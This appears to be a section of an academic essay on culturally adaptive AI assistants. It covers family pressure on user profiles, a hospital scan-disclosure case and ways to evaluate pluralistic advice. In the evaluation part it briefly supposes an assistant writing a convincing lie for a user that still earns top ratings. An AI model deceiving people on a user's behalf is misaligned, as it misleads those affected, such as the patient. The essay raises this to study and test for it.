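An assistant that presents several views does not have to guess which one a user holds, but this works only if the assistant can describe each view in terms its supporters would accept.

The nearest evidence comes from the explanations that models gave for their choices in CCD-Bench. Rahman and Salam found that 87.9 per cent of these explanations mentioned at least two cultural values, but the same few values, such as achievement and planning for the future, kept recurring. Only 5.7 per cent mentioned equality between men and women, and only 5.2 per cent mentioned assertiveness.

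The models were explaining one choice, so these figures don't show what they would leave out if asked to survey opinion. The figures do suggest checking whether an assistant's advice omits views that are common in the user's country. A married woman could read three thoughtful reasons for and against keeping her job without learning that many people in her country think her husband should do half the housework.

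### Settings that other people choose

Clinics, schools and employers can set up an assistant for the people who use it. A clinic knows the local law, its own staff and whether an interpreter is available, so its instructions can be more useful than a developer's guess about a whole country. But the clinic may want to avoid complaints from relatives, and its patients may not know that it has given the assistant instructions. Anthropic's constitution lets companies that deploy Claude restrict what it does, but not turn it against its users. A clinic could therefore stop Claude from discussing test results, but not have it tell patients that abnormal results are normal.

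Relatives can influence a profile even when it belongs to the user. A husband may sit beside his wife while she fills it in, or read it later on her phone. If he makes her choose "my husband's view comes first", the assistant will repeat his opinion whenever she asks for advice in private. A visible profile is easier for her to correct, but it also lets him check whether she has changed it.

An assistant can't reliably detect whether a woman is putting her family first willingly or under pressure, so it needs rules that protect her even when it notices nothing. A cultural setting could change whom the assistant suggests involving and how it phrases advice, but it should never remove an option or safety information. Suppose that 1,000 women choose to put their families first, 900 willingly and 100 under pressure. If the assistant tells each woman that she may decide differently, the 100 learn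 something that their relatives may have kept from them, while the other 900 read one unnecessary sentence.

Settings about authority should expire after some months unless the user renews them. She should be able to override them in a single conversation without changing the saved profile or leaving a record that other people can open. Everyone who shares an account needs a separate profile. If a user's words contradict her profile, for instance if she writes that her husband checks her phone, the assistant should follow her words and suggest a safer way to get help.

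### One scan, three users

In the hospital case, suppose the son has his mother's scan report and asks an assistant to write a softened account of it. Later she opens the same assistant and asks what the report means. The hospital then introduces the assistant for all its patients and instructs it to speak to relatives first. The table shows what the assistant should do under each of the four answers on defaults.

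| Default | The son | The mother | The hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autonomy-centred default | Help with gentle, true wording and suggest asking her what she wants to know | Explain the report at the pace she chooses | Tell patients first unless they have chosen otherwise |
| Local default | Help more readily where families usually break such news | Perhaps suggest having a relative with her, then explain | Follow local law and custom, which may conflict |
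| Following the individual | Ask whether she has left the news to him | Answer, because she has asked | Ask each patient on admission |
| Several views | Describe different ways of telling her, after suggesting how to learn her wishes | Explain the report and offer different ways to hear it | Describe the possible arrangements and let each patient choose |

Under all four defaults, the assistant can help the son be gentle, but it must stay honest. It could write, "The scan found a growth that needs treatment, and the doctor will answer anything you want to ask." It should not write that the scan found an ulcer. If the patient has asked not to know, the son can avoid a false story by telling her that the doctors are dealing with it and that she can ask at any time. If she has to consent to an operation the next day, even a gentle account must include what she needs to know to decide.

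Privacy also limits what the assistant should help with. The assistant cannot tell whether the hospital was entitled to give him the report. It can explain words in a document he already has, but it should not help him get into her medical records or change her contact details so that future results go to him.

The defaults differ least over the mother's question, since she is asking about her own body. This is the hardest case for the local default, because if it sent her back to her son for an answer, it would repeat what some doctors did to the Chinese patients whom Li, Walker and Nie interviewed. The assistant can first ask whether she wants a short explanation or the details, and whether she wants to hear about the outlook. It should then answer truthfully and urge her to confirm the reading with her doctor, who has seen the scan itself.

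Her son's earlier conversation must not affect that answer. If they share an account, a stored note such as "avoid the word cancer" may have come from him, so the assistant should ask the person now typing what she wants. He is also entitled to some privacy, so the assistant should not volunteer that he asked about the scan yesterday. It should decline every request to discuss other users' conversations, so that declining hers does not reveal that he had one.

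The hospital's instruction affects the most people and is the hardest to defend. An autonomy-centred default and one that follows the individual would both reject it as a general rule for competent patients, but both would let a patient choose it. Someone who favours local defaults might accept the instruction in Nanjing, where the law leaves doctors some discretion, but in Taipei speaking to relatives could not replace informing the patient. Setting out several views would work at admission, but not after the assistant has told the patient's son.

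The hospital may have good reasons to keep test results out of a chat, such as wanting a doctor present when the patient hears them. The assistant can then write, "I can't discuss results here, but you can ask Dr Chen for them," but it cannot honestly write that there are no results yet when there are. Under the World Medical Association's rule on confidentiality, the assistant needs the patient's agreement or legal authority before giving her results to a relative, and the hospital should ask for that agreement in private.

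### Testing whether it works

Closeness to a national average is a poor test of whether an assistant meets users' different expectations. Suppose that advice runs from 1 (leave it to the family) to 5 (decide alone), and that 70 per cent of a country's people want advice at 2 and 30 per cent want it at 5. The national average is 2.9. An assistant that always gives advice at 2.9 matches the average but suits nobody. An assistant that asks each user and adapts also averages 2.9 and suits everyone, yet both get the same score. A third that always gives advice at 2 would suit 70 per cent of users but not the other 30 per cent.

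Evaluators should ask users in each country whether the assistant's advice fitted what they wanted, whether they understood their options and whether they felt pushed. They should compare versions of the assistant within a country rather than raw scores between countries, because people in some places may be more likely to approve of whatever a researcher shows them.

They should also report results separately for women, young people and dissenters. They could identify dissenters beforehand by asking participants who should decide about their own marriage, work and health, and noting who disagrees with most people in their country. Each group has to be large enough to give precise percentages. The margin of error is at most about 5 points either way with about 400 people, but about 10 with 100.

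User ratings miss some failures. The son might give the top rating to an assistant that wrote a convincing lie for him, so evaluators also need to ask people in his mother's position for their views and have experts check the facts.

Evaluators can find other failures by changing one detail at a time. If a woman writes that she wants to keep her job, changing her country from Germany to India may change the legal information and the practical risks, but the assistant should still treat keeping the job as her wish. If her country stays the same and she writes instead that she wants her parents to decide, the advice should change. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) offers a way to score such tests by labelling each possible answer in advance with the values it expresses. *CCBENCH* (2026) uses health questions that imply a user's norms without stating them, which is closer to how patients write.

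Pressure is the hardest failure to test with real users. Evaluators can begin with invented conversations, such as one in which a profile puts the husband first but the wife writes that she is afraid of him. To learn what happens to real women, evaluators would have to speak to each woman alone some weeks later. They should agree on a safe time and method with her in advance, because a message her husband reads could endanger her.
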